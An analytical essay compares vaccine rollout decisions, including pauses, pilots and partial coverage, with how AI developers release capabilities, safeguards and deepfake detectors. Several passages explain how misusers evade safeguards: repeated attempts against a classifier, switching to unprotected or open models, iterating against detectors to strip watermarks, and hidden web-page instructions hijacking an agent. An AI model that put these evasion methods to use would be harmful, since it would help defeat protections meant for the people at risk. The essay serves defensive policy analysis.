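*Cerebral Venous Sinus Thrombosis following COVID-19 Vaccination* collected 552 published cases of clots in brain veins after any COVID-19 vaccine, of which 492 followed AstraZeneca's. The clots appeared a median of nine days after the injection. These counts don't give a rate, because doctors choose which cases to publish and calculating a rate also requires the number of doses of each vaccine. But American officials knew from the European reports what to look for, which probably helps explain why they acted on only six cases.

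The rarest harm with a reliable rate led to the fastest suspension.

| Vaccine | Cases per million people vaccinated | When the harm appeared | First use to suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | About 4 | 6 to 15 days after the dose in the first 15 cases | 6 weeks |
| Swine flu | About 10 extra | Within weeks | 10 weeks |
| Rotavirus | About 100 extra | Mostly within two weeks | 10 months |
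| Dengue | Perhaps 10,000 extra, among children never infected | Most often in the third year | About 20 months |

The Johnson & Johnson clots were distinctive and came soon after the injection, at a time when millions of people were getting the vaccine. The dengue vaccine's harm was much more common among the children at risk than the clots were among Johnson & Johnson recipients, but it looked like ordinary dengue and often came years later.

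### Hepatitis B in The Gambia

Some programmes have staged their rollouts to learn from them. The Gambia introduced a hepatitis B vaccine area by area between 1986 and 1990, in a stepped-wedge study of about 125,000 infants. The main question was whether vaccinating infants would prevent liver cancer in adulthood, since the virus can stay in the body for life and cause the cancer. *20-Years of Population-Based Cancer Registration in Hepatitis B and Liver Cancer Prevention* (Bah, Carrieri and colleagues, 2013) describes the national cancer registry that the study required.

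Researchers could measure the vaccine's effect on carrying the virus much sooner than its effect on cancer. *Strategies for prevention of gastrointestinal cancers in developing countries* reports that vaccinated people were 94% less likely to carry the virus at about 21 years (95% confidence interval 77% to 99%). Researchers expected the cancer result to take 30 to 35 years, and *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reported in 2022 that it was still to come. The Gambia sensibly did not wait for it and offered the vaccine to all infants from 1990.

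Lost records also made the follow-up harder. For *Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B*, Peto, Mendy and colleagues (2014) recruited 2,670 young adults born during the rollout but could definitely link only 28% of them to their infant vaccination records.

### The malaria vaccine pilot

The malaria vaccine RTS,S worked in a trial of more than 15,000 children, but the results raised three safety questions. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reports 21 cases of meningitis among vaccinated children in the older of the trial's two age groups, and one in the control group, which was half the size. The same age group had 43 cases of cerebral malaria, a severe form that affects the brain, among vaccinated children and 10 among controls. Across both age groups, 2.4% of vaccinated girls died, compared with 1.3% of girls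 in the control group.

The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore asked for a large pilot before recommending the vaccine widely. Asante, Mathanga and colleagues (2024) describe the pilot in *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi divided their pilot regions into 158 areas and chose half at random to start in 2019. The pilot had to settle the three safety questions, measure the effect on severe malaria and deaths, and find out whether ordinary clinics could deliver four doses. WHO's advisers agreed early on that WHO could recommend the vaccine more widely if the safety problems did not recur and the other data suggested a benefit.

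After two years, more than 650,000 children had received a first dose. Meningitis was no more common in the vaccinating areas than in the comparison areas, and the vaccine's effect on deaths was similar for girls and boys. The rate of cerebral malaria was 1.03 times as high in the vaccinating areas, but the confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.74 was too wide to rule out the harm seen in the trial. Hospital admissions for severe malaria were 32% lower. WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021.

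By 2026, researchers had four years of data on deaths. They compared children young enough to have been offered three doses with children outside that age range. CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids* reports that 5,576 eligible and 7,534 ineligible children had died in the vaccinating areas, a ratio of 0.74. In the comparison areas the numbers were 6,152 and 7,044, a ratio of 0.87. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.85, or about 15% fewer deaths. The study's own estimate was 13.2%.

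This method corrects for differences between areas in how completely people report deaths, provided those differences affect both age groups equally. Passive reports would have been a poor substitute. Schellenberg and colleagues point out that clinics gave most RTS,S doses at ages when children got no other vaccine. Parents and doctors in the vaccinating areas might therefore have reported a coincidental case of meningitis as a side effect, while those in the comparison areas would have had no vaccine to blame. Officials could then have withdrawn a life-saving vaccine over a false alarm.

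### What pauses cost

Pausing a vaccine can lead to deaths by delaying protection. MacNeil and colleagues report a model of what would happen if the US resumed the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for all adults at half the earlier rate. In the model, resuming would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. The actual pause lasted ten days. Scaling the model's results to ten days at the full rate gives roughly 60 to 160 deaths prevented and three clotting cases. This probably overstates how many deaths the pause caused, because many people could get the same vaccine later or choose another brand.

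The pause gave officials time to warn doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common treatment for other clots. But it is hard to show that the warning saved lives. Oliver and colleagues report that five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated after it. They suggest that severe cases progressed too quickly for the warning to help, though there were too few patients to be sure.

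The balance also varied greatly between groups. For every million doses given to women aged 50 and over, the vaccine would prevent an estimated 394 deaths and cause one clotting case. For women aged 18 to 49, it would prevent six deaths and cause seven clotting cases. An advisory committee still voted 10–4 to resume for all adults, with a warning. In December it voted 15–0 to prefer other vaccines. The estimated clotting risk for younger women had hardly changed, but there was much less reason to accept it because other vaccines were by then plentiful.

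The evidence on public confidence is mixed. After the pause began, willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% to 19%. In one survey, about half of unvaccinated people said they were now less likely to get any COVID-19 vaccine, but in another poll, 40% said they were more likely to get one than a month earlier. These polls measured intentions over a few days, so they don't show how many people went without a vaccine.

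In the Philippines, suspending the dengue vaccine broke public trust in it and increased anxiety about vaccines in general. Many people blamed the vaccine for any case of dengue in a vaccinated child, although it gave only partial protection, so some cases would have happened anyway. But it's hard to separate the effect of the suspension from that of learning about the harm, and hiding the risk could have done more damage later. According to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*, doctors' trust in vaccine safety measures survived the withdrawal of the rotavirus vaccine.

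That withdrawal probably did more harm outside the United States. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* says that it delayed efforts against rotavirus worldwide, and US regulators did not license another vaccine until 2006. Rotavirus still killed an estimated 453,000 children in 2008, mostly in poorer countries, according to *Safety study of live, oral human rotavirus vaccine*. A risk of one bowel obstruction per 10,000 infants may be unacceptable where hospitals can treat severe diarrhoea, but worth taking where many children die of it.

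Careful pilots also delay benefits. WHO recommended the malaria vaccine six years after asking for the pilot, and malaria killed an estimated 619,000 people in 2021, mostly young African children. Limited supply would have restricted the benefit of an earlier recommendation, and in 2024 Asante and colleagues still expected a shortage lasting four to six years.

### What AI developers have

Investigators found these rare harms most reliably when they had records of who received which vaccine, a comparable unvaccinated group, independent experts to review the evidence, and officials with the power to stop the vaccinations. AI developers have some of these advantages.

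A developer that hosts its model can keep more detailed records of use than any vaccination programme. But these records rarely show what happens to users afterwards, in the way hospital records can for vaccinated people. The developer can also easily create comparison groups with A/B tests, but these help it find harms only if it measures harms as well as what users like.

Independent review is weaker for AI than it was in the malaria vaccine pilot, where an outside board examined the safety data every six months. Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test what models can do, which is different from regularly reviewing harms among users. However, developers of hosted models have more power to stop a deployment than health officials have to stop a vaccination programme, because they can withdraw a model from people already using it, while a doctor can't take back an injection.

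Developers also need background rates. If 50 of a chatbot's 10 million users have a mental-health crisis in a week, that could be more or fewer than usual. The developer can't tell which without knowing how often similar people who don't use the chatbot have one.

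## How releasing a safeguard differs from releasing a health benefit

Vaccination programmes are a good model for some AI releases but a misleading one for others, because developers release three different things to protect people: dual-use capabilities for defenders, protective products such as patches and detectors, and safeguards that restrict what users can do with a model. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos 5, its models helped software makers produce patches, and it put classifiers on the publicly available Fable 5 to block dangerous requests.

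Of all safeguards, a patch is most like a vaccine. It makes the people who install it safer from one particular threat, and nearly all of them would want it if they knew about the flaw.

A dual-use capability is more like the laboratory equipment scientists use to develop vaccines than like a vaccine. The equipment protects nobody until skilled people use it to make a vaccine, and a hostile laboratory could use it to make a virus more dangerous.

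Unlike a health benefit, a safeguard on an AI model mainly protects people other than the user, and a user who wants to misuse the model can switch to another company's.

### Who benefits and who accepts it

A vaccine protects the person who receives it and sometimes that person's contacts. When a classifier stops a user from writing malware, the user gets only a refusal, while the protection goes to the intended victims, who may never have heard of the model.

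Both patterns have exceptions. The safeguards in Claude for Chrome protect the user, because they stop hidden instructions on a web page from making the agent act against the user's interests. Some vaccinations mainly benefit people other than the recipient. Boys get the rubella vaccine largely to protect unborn babies, since rubella is usually mild in children but can cause severe birth defects if a woman catches it early in pregnancy.

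The people at greatest risk from a disease have the most reason to accept a vaccine, while people who plan to misuse a model have the most reason to avoid its safeguards. A company could persuade 99% of its customers to accept a new safeguard, and the remaining 1% could include everyone it was meant to stop.

Vulnerable people don't always volunteer, though. Ee and Kraprayoon note that too few elderly people in China had taken up COVID-19 vaccines, which contributed to a wave of deaths when the government ended its "zero Covid" policy. Many would-be misusers are also less determined than a professional criminal. Commey distinguishes between sophisticated attackers, who can strip the safeguards from an open model, and opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy. As starting values, he assumes that an open model's default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model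 13% less useful for defence. Both numbers are guesses, but the distinction is sensible, because someone who asks for malware on impulse may well give up at the first refusal.

### Scarcity and trust

In early 2021, officials had to decide who would be vaccinated first because there were too few doses. A developer can copy a finished patch or classifier for almost nothing, so there is no shortage. Mozilla, for example, could offer its Firefox patches to every user on the same day.

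The expert help needed to use a protective product can still be scarce. In University at Buffalo's *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), the researcher Siwei Lyu says that journalists, police and social media users often had to go through an expert like him to check suspicious media. He built a free website that anyone could use instead. Hosted models also need computing power, so a developer may have to ration a capability even if it trusts everyone who applies.

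Unlike a doctor vaccinating an 85-year-old, a developer that provides a model for finding software flaws has to ask what the recipient will do with it. Its order of access therefore depends on trust at least as much as on need. In this respect, a vaccine programme is a poor guide to Project Glasswing, however much the partners have to protect.

The oral polio vaccine can also harm people who never received it, because it contains a weakened live virus that can spread to contacts and, very rarely, regain the ability to cause paralysis. But nobody can use the vaccine to harm a chosen victim, so health workers have no reason to vet the children who receive it.

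Some AI tools are of so little use to attackers that developers can rank recipients by need alone. Ee and Kraprayoon list several, including tools that keep an inventory of an organisation's machines, manage their settings or connect related security alerts. A tool that lists a water company's own computers is of very little use to a criminal, so it could go first to the utilities with the weakest security. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest that developers could train models on data for this kind of defensive work. If that succeeded, vetting would matter less and more small organisations could get the tools early.

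### Opponents who study the release

Viruses adapt to vaccines, which is why manufacturers update the influenza vaccine every year. But viruses mutate by chance, and the versions that escape immunity take time to spread. A person trying to get past a safeguard can read the developer's announcement, buy an account, try a hundred variations in an afternoon and share the one that works.

Leaky vaccines are a closer comparison, because the risk of infection builds up with each exposure. Xing and colleagues cite a study of an incarcerated population in which closer contact with infectious people was associated with a higher risk of infection and weaker estimated protection from the vaccine.

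An attacker can deliberately expose a safeguard to repeated attempts. If the safeguard blocks 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance with that account falls to 27%. The attacker can open another account, but closing accounts is still a stronger defence than most people have against a virus, since they can't stop meeting others after the third exposure.

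Some safeguards have no determined opponent. For example, a chatbot may direct people in a mental-health crisis to a helpline, and few of them will try to get around this. A developer can learn much more about such a safeguard from an ordinary trial, because later users are not studying the earlier results for ways to defeat it.

### Recall and repair

A vaccine keeps protecting the people who received it after the vaccination programme stops, but a safeguard on a hosted model works only while the developer runs it. If the developer switches it off because it blocks too many harmless requests, everyone loses that protection at once.

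The developer can also repair a hosted safeguard for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifier in June. Correcting a vaccine means asking people to come back for another dose. This difference is a good reason to be less cautious about trying a new safeguard on a hosted model than about approving a new vaccine, provided the model itself isn't much more dangerous than the last one.

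Safeguards in an open-weight model are the exception, because the developer can't make anyone install a better version. Watermarks, hidden signals that some AI generators add to their output, have a similar weakness. Google says its SynthID system has marked more than 180 billion images and videos, according to iAfrica's *Google Opens SynthID Detector Globally*. If somebody found an easy way to remove the mark, Google could strengthen the mark on new images but not on copies people had already saved.

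### What partial coverage achieves

Suppose 80% of a population receives a vaccine that works for 90% of the people who get it. The vaccine directly protects 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the population. Herd immunity may protect some of the rest, because a disease has trouble spreading when enough people are immune.

If the vaccine also blocks transmission and people mix at random, each case infects an average of 0.28 × R0 others. For a disease with an R0 of 3, that is 0.84, so outbreaks die out and even the unprotected 28% are fairly safe. For a disease with an R0 of 6, it is 1.68, so the disease keeps spreading, but more slowly.

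Now suppose companies put a safeguard on the models that serve 80% of would-be misusers. The safeguard blocks all of them, but 90% of them switch to an unprotected model and do the same harm. The other 10% give up, so the safeguard prevents 8% of misuse (0.8 × 0.1).

More generally, the share of misuse prevented is c × b × (1 − s), where c is the share of misusers whom the protected models serve, b is the share of those misusers whom the safeguard blocks, and s is the share of blocked misusers who switch to unprotected models. In this example, if the safeguard blocked only 90% of those misusers, it would prevent 7.2% of misuse.

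The formula assumes that every misuser would do the same amount of harm and that the replacement model is just as good. The table keeps c at 80% and b at 100%, and varies the switching rate. The last column assumes that people who switch can do only half as much harm with the replacement.

| Blocked misusers who switch | Harm prevented, equally good replacement | Harm prevented, replacement half as harmful |
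|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 75% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 44% |
| 100% | 0% | 40% |

A safeguard can be worth having even if nearly everyone switches to unprotected models, as long as those models are much weaker. But it loses most of its value for a given task once a free unprotected model can do that task equally well.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the switching rate for AI misuse. A developer can count the people it blocks but can't see what they do after they leave. The rate probably also varies with users' skill. Suppose 90 of 100 would-be misusers are casual and ten are skilled, and 80% of each group use the protected models. If half of the blocked casual users give up and all the skilled ones switch, the safeguard stops 36 of the 100 people. But if each skilled attacker does ten times as much harm as a casual one, it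 prevents only 19% of the harm. In this example, a developer that reported the number of people stopped could make the safeguard look nearly twice as effective at preventing harm as it is.

The value of extra coverage also differs. With an R0 of 3 and a 90% effective vaccine, vaccinating about 74% of people is enough to make outbreaks shrink, so reaching the last quarter matters less. If 90% of blocked misusers switch to an unprotected model, extending a safeguard from 80% to 99% of misusers raises the harm prevented only from 8% to 9.9%. If the last 1% of the market then adopted the safeguard and no unprotected model remained, it would prevent all of the harm. Full coverage is impossible for any task that a downloadable model can already do, so for those tasks developers and governments will usually achieve more by protecting the likely targets.

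Patches fall between these two cases. They can produce something like herd immunity against a worm, a program that copies itself from one vulnerable computer to another, because the worm runs out of machines to infect. But a human attacker who chooses targets can look for a hospital that hasn't installed the patch.

### When partial coverage does harm

Partial vaccination can make things worse, and rubella is the classic example. If a programme vaccinates only some children, the virus circulates less, so the others tend to catch it later in life, and more women may catch it while pregnant.

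Suppose that without a vaccine, people catch rubella at an average age of eight. In a simple model with the same risk every year, about 10% of people catch it between the ages of 18 and 40. If a programme vaccinates half of all infants, the yearly risk for unvaccinated people halves. Total infections fall by about half, but 12% of people now catch rubella between 18 and 40. With 80% coverage, the figure falls to about 5%.

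Something like this happened in Greece. Doctors began vaccinating one-year-olds against rubella in the 1970s, but coverage stayed below half during the 1980s. An epidemic in 1993 infected many young adults, and an unusual number of babies were born with rubella-related defects in the following months. Countries can avoid this problem by also vaccinating teenage girls and women who are not yet immune.

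A safeguard could backfire in a comparable way by moving misuse to models that nobody monitors. Suppose a developer could identify and stop 20% of the misusers on its service by watching how they behave over several weeks. If it blocks them immediately instead, and 90% switch to a model they run on their own computers, it stops only the other 10%. This is a reason to combine refusals with monitoring when free models are equally good. But it would be reckless to let people carry on misusing a model much stronger than anything they could download.

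### Detectors given to journalists first

Detectors of AI-made media protect people without giving them a way to attack anyone, yet developers have often released these detectors to journalists and researchers first. The two main kinds are watermark detectors, which look for a signal that the generator added, and forensic detectors, which look for traces left by the generation process.

The usual argument for restricting deepfake detectors is that forgers can use them to improve their fakes. A forger changes an image slightly, checks it with the detector, keeps the change if the detector is less sure the image is fake, and repeats this until the detector misses it. In 2020 the newsletter Dynamically Typed described Microsoft's limited release of its Video Authenticator as an attempt to slow down forgers, who would surely train new models to fool it.

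Google's detector is the clearest current case. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a tool that finds Google's watermark. Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waitlist, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*. Google opened the tool to everyone in October 2026. Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reports that people have to log in and get about ten checks a day. A Google spokesperson reportedly said this was to stop them from working out how to remove the watermark.

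Limiting the number of checks is probably a better defence than limiting who can make them. At ten checks a day, a forger who needed 10,000 would have to spend 1,000 days on one account, or obtain 1,000 accounts to finish in one day, while most people only want to check a few suspicious pictures. A newsroom could easily need more during an election, so Google could give verified newsrooms a higher limit.

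The waitlist was also less of a barrier than it looked. From November 2025, anyone could ask Google's Gemini app whether an image came from Google's AI (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). So for most of a year, forgers could test images without access to the restricted detector.

OpenAI moved in a similar order with images. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) introduced detection tools for researchers, and *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced a public preview of a checking tool. In July, OpenAI added audio and let organisations build the checks into their own software. This integration is convenient for newsrooms and social networks, but it could also help forgers automate tests of their fakes unless OpenAI limits the number of checks.

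OpenAI restricted its text detector for a different reason. In October 2026 it began adding a watermark to ChatGPT's text for users in the EU, but let only approved researchers and expert organisations use the detector. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that the company said it did this partly because the detector's reliability was limited. The detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages (tokens are words or pieces of words), but in only 80% of 200-token passages. In a test of edited text, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

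A negative result from a detector this weak is little evidence that a human wrote the essay. Suppose ChatGPT wrote half the essays a teacher receives, a quarter of the words in those essays were then changed, and the detector never flags human work. If the detector finds no watermark in an essay, the chance that ChatGPT wrote it falls only from 50% to about 45%. A teacher who took that result as proof of honest work would be wrong almost half the time, so it makes sense to let researchers test the detector first.

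The EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, published in June 2026, takes reliability into account in deciding who should get detection tools. Companies can follow the code to support their compliance with the AI Act. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that companies should generally give users a free detector, but that only specialists should get less reliable methods, such as detecting watermarks in ordinary text. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that forensic detection is optional because the code describes it as too immature. Anthropic has said that future Claude models will watermark their text too, so more companies will soon have to decide who can use their detectors.

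In 2024, two American universities made opposite choices about who could use their deepfake detectors. Northwestern University's *Deepfake-Detection System Is Now Live* (2024) describes a free system for verified journalists, who had to apply with a work email address from a recognised news organisation. That requirement would presumably exclude many freelancers. Two months later, the University at Buffalo announced that its system was open to everyone. Neither announcement shows which approach caught more fakes or helped more forgers.

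Wider access to a detector doesn't help identify fakes from generators it doesn't cover. iAfrica reports that Google's tool recognises media from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. Meta, xAI, Stability and Midjourney were not taking part, and open-weight generators are outside the scheme. Google's representative in West Africa suggested the tool could help before Nigeria's 2027 election. In August, Nigeria's military had to disown an AI-generated video of its Chief of Defence Staff making partisan statements. But as iAfrica points out, someone who wants to deceive voters is unlikely to use a generator that marks its output, which is another case of the switching problem. A journalist who gets a negative result therefore still doesn't know whether the video is real.

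### Lockdowns, vaccines and cyber defence

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to AI models with a lockdown, which buys time but doesn't cure anyone. In their analogy, the vaccine is a set of AI tools that help defenders patch software, sort through reported flaws and keep track of their machines. They want governments to produce and distribute these tools as urgently as the United States developed COVID-19 vaccines under Operation Warp Speed.

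The comparison rightly likens the vaccine to the finished tool, which provides the protection, and treats access to the model as a way to make that tool. It also explains overload well. Ee and Kraprayoon note that COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals because patients arrived faster than staff could treat them, and they expected software flaws to arrive faster than maintainers could patch them. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, which supports that expectation.

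They use China as an example of how a society can waste the time that restrictions give it. Its early lockdowns stopped the virus, and people travelled freely inside the country for about two years. But the Chinese vaccines were weaker than the leading Western ones and too few old people took them, so when the restrictions ended, many people died. Similarly, a year of restricted access would do little for a hospital that didn't use the year to prepare.

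The lockdown part of the comparison is weaker. A lockdown slows the virus itself, while restricting one company's model doesn't stop its rivals from building another. Ee and Kraprayoon accept this and warn that open models will keep improving. A lockdown also applies to most of the population, whereas restricted access gives the selected organisations an advantage over everyone else, so they may have little reason to want it to end.

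A vaccine is also much easier to use than a security tool. A nurse can give an injection in minutes and the patient needs no training, but a hospital needs staff who can supervise a new tool. A government that counted deliveries of a security tool the way it counts vaccine doses would therefore overstate how many hospitals were safer.

Their practical proposals deal with much of this. National laboratories could build digital copies of the systems that control water or power plants, so developers can test tools without risking the real ones. Operators would report what doesn't work, and people would keep control of critical decisions until a tool had proved reliable. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to make them for customers with little money. Advance purchases helped speed up COVID-19 vaccines, and this is probably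 the most useful part of the comparison.

### Which vaccination findings apply to AI

| Finding from vaccination | Does it apply to AI releases? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an objective before ranking groups | Yes | Protecting the most people and preventing the worst harm can lead to different orders |
| Small trials miss rare harms | Yes | The same calculation works for accidental harms |
| Compare harms with the background rate | Yes | Some users would have come to harm anyway |
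| Pausing a release has costs | Yes | People lose the benefits while they wait |
| Give scarce supplies to those for whom they prevent the most harm | With changes | For a dual-use capability, recipients must also be trustworthy and able to use it |
| Simple rules can help by speeding up delivery | With changes | This works for patches, but looser rules for a dual-use capability also admit attackers |
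| A trial with no cases puts an upper limit on the risk | With changes | The limit doesn't cover attackers who adapt or wait for general release |
| Offer unused supplies to the next group | Not for dual-use capabilities | Unused access doesn't expire, and the next group may include attackers |
| People at greatest risk have the most reason to accept protection | Not for safeguards | The people a safeguard should stop have the most reason to avoid it |
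| High coverage also protects the people it misses | Not for safeguards, and for patches mainly against worms | Misusers can switch models, and attackers can look for unpatched machines |
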